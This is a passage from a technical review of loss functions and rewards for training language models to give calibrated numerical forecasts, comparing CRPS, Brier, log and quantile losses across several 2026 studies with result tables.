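| Value head, CRPS | 0.58 | 0.907 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared error | **0.60** | **0.822** |

The advantage of the last row comes from the training method and doesn't show that squared error is the better loss, because the value head trained on squared error did worse than the other two. For that head, Park and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network, whereas reinforcement learning changed the language model.

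### Stated distributions with a CRPS reward

If a model states its whole distribution in one answer, training doesn't need to divide credit among samples. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The model read the code of a new kernel and of a reference version, then gave probabilities for eight ranges of relative speed, from much slower to much faster.

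They trained gpt-oss-20b with a reward for naming the correct range, alone or combined with a Brier score or a CRPS. The first column below shows how useful the forecasts are for finding fast kernels, by comparing the best speed found when testing only the most promising candidates with the best speed available. Every row except the untrained model's gives changes from that model.

| Reward | Speed recovered | Calibration error | Forecast error |
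|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct range | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct range plus CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range plus Brier | **+2.1 points** | **−0.106** | +0.130 |

Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to rank kernels better than the Brier score did, because it takes the order of the ranges into account. The way they scaled the scores may explain why it didn't. If the model believes that two neighbouring ranges are equally likely, claiming certainty about one instead of reporting 50% for each raises the expected Brier loss by 0.25. It raises the expected CRPS by only 0.036, because they divided the CRPS by seven, the number of boundaries between ranges. This made the CRPS reward seven times weaker than the Brier reward for mistakes between neighbours, while the reward for the correct range stayed the same.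 The model trained with the CRPS behaved almost like the one trained on correctness alone.

The gain in speed recovered could be chance, since repeated runs of the untrained model had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Calibration improved by much more than the variation between runs, but the Brier-trained model still had a calibration error of about 0.34.

All three rewards increased the forecast error, which is the absolute gap between the true speed and a typical speed for the range the model rates most probable. This measure scores the model's mode by absolute error, which the median minimises on average. The model's full distribution may have improved even though the forecast error rose.

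### Likelihood against CRPS

With supervised training, a language model can learn a distribution from the log score or the CRPS without sampling any answers. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, have the model write every number with the same number of digits. They can then calculate the probability of any range from a few digit probabilities. For two-digit months, the probability of 23 or less is

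$$p(0)+p(1)+p(2)\,\big[p(0\mid2)+p(1\mid2)+p(2\mid2)+p(3\mid2)\big]$$

where $p(0)$ is the probability that the first digit is 0, and $p(0\mid 2)$ is the probability that 0 follows a first digit of 2. Calculating the probability at every threshold would give the exact CRPS. To save time, Yan and colleagues pick two thresholds at random for each training example, out of 9,999, and weight the results so that they are right on average.

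They compared the two losses on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution for every question. Each result is an average over three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and lower values are better.

| Training loss | CRPS | Squared distance from true distribution | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | **0.2165** | **0.0034** | **7.84** |
| CRPS | 0.2197 | 0.0058 | 8.16 |

Training on the log loss gave a better CRPS than training on the CRPS itself. The difference was only 1.5% because most of the CRPS comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove. The avoidable part, shown in the middle column, was 70% higher after CRPS training.

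Random thresholds are a likely cause, because each example gave the CRPS-trained model only two noisy comparisons, while the log loss used every digit of the answer. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on log scores at two random thresholds, and its CRPS was slightly worse still, at 0.2219. The log-loss models reached their best validation score after about 800 updates, while the CRPS models needed about 2,000 of the 2,250. A longer run or more thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

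The method also lets a model learn from questions that have only partly resolved. If a product is 12 months late and still hasn't shipped, its final delay is unknown, but the model can be rewarded for the total probability it gave to delays longer than 12 months. Discarding such cases would leave mostly the products that shipped quickly, so the model would learn to expect delays that are too short.

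Yan and colleagues tested this on the running times of programs, with artificial time limits that hid 45% of the training outcomes. Using the limits as partial information gave a CRPS of 0.0083 milliseconds. Discarding the unfinished programs gave 0.0089, and treating each one as if it had finished just after its limit gave 0.0102. The method assumes that the time limit is unrelated to the outcome, given the evidence. A company that stops reporting on a product because the project is in trouble would violate that assumption.

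### Quantile outputs

According to *Toto 2.0* (2026), quantile outputs are now standard among the leading models built specifically for time series. The paper's own model gives nine quantiles for each future time, from 0.1 to 0.9, and trains on their average quantile loss. The previous version combined several bell-shaped curves, but that became numerically unstable as the model grew. The new model can produce quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 0.7 quantile below the 0.6 quantile, so the program sorts them before use.

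A forecast of nine quantiles can still leave out an important risk. For the delayed product, the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 are 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 6 and 6 months. The 10% chance of a 30-month wait lies entirely above the 0.9 quantile, so it doesn't appear. Someone who worries about such delays needs the 0.95 or 0.99 quantile as well.

General language models have more trouble with this format. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of forecasts that depend on planned interventions, asked language models only for the median, because requests for many quantiles led to formatting errors that persisted on retries. It then compared their quantile loss at the median with the time-series models' average loss over nine levels, and acknowledges that this puts the language models at a disadvantage. For the delayed product, an honest forecaster's expected quantile loss is 1.90 at the median but averages 1.70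 over the nine levels, so two equally good forecasters would get different scores.

### Squared error on the average answer

Squared error doesn't have to remove the spread from a model's answers if it scores their average instead of each sample. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for judge models, which grade the quality of a text with a number. After the model writes its reasoning, a program reads the probability of each possible digit and calculates the mean of the digits weighted by probability, $\hat y$. The loss is $(\hat y - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct grade.

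Because $\hat y$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can use calculus to work out directly how the digit probabilities should change, and it needs reinforcement learning only for the reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between the models' grades and the correct ones on four tests. A score of 100 means a perfect correlation.

| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 63.2 |
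| Reward for the exact grade | 64.1 |
| Squared error on the most likely grade | 63.4 |
| Squared error on the mean grade, plus a log score | **67.9** |

Replacing exact match with squared error made little difference as long as the reward used only the most likely grade. Zhang and colleagues explain that many rollouts already ended in the same grade and so got the same reward, whether the model gave that grade a probability of 80% or 90%. The mean grade differs between those two cases, so a reward based on it provides a training signal.

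A loss on the mean doesn't penalize spread, but it doesn't favour spread that matches the model's belief either. For the delayed product, a model that samples from its belief has a mean of 6.2 months, so it has the same loss as a model that always predicts 6.2 months or one that gives even odds to 0 and 12.4 months. The added log score favours the first of these models. Without the log score, the correlation was 66.0, so most of the improvement came from the squared error on the mean.

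### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one language model under squared, absolute and log losses on the same skewed outcomes and checks which quantity it reports. Turtel and colleagues varied only the reward, but their questions were yes/no, so the best forecast was the event's probability under every strictly proper score. The forecasters in Gneiting's simulation calculated their reports from a known distribution rather than learning them.

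*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a simple curve to simulated data in which many points fall well below what is achievable. Squared error pulls the curve down toward the bulk of the points, while quantile loss at level 0.98 keeps it near the top. Fitting a curve with calculus usually yields the quantity that minimizes the loss, but training a language model on a few sampled answers per question may not.

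The experiment would be easy to run with simulated questions whose true distributions are known. Researchers would need to record both a single answer and many samples for each question, since a model can report the right average while its samples have the wrong spread. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) offers a further check by training small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity the mean, median and most likely output of its sampling distribution.
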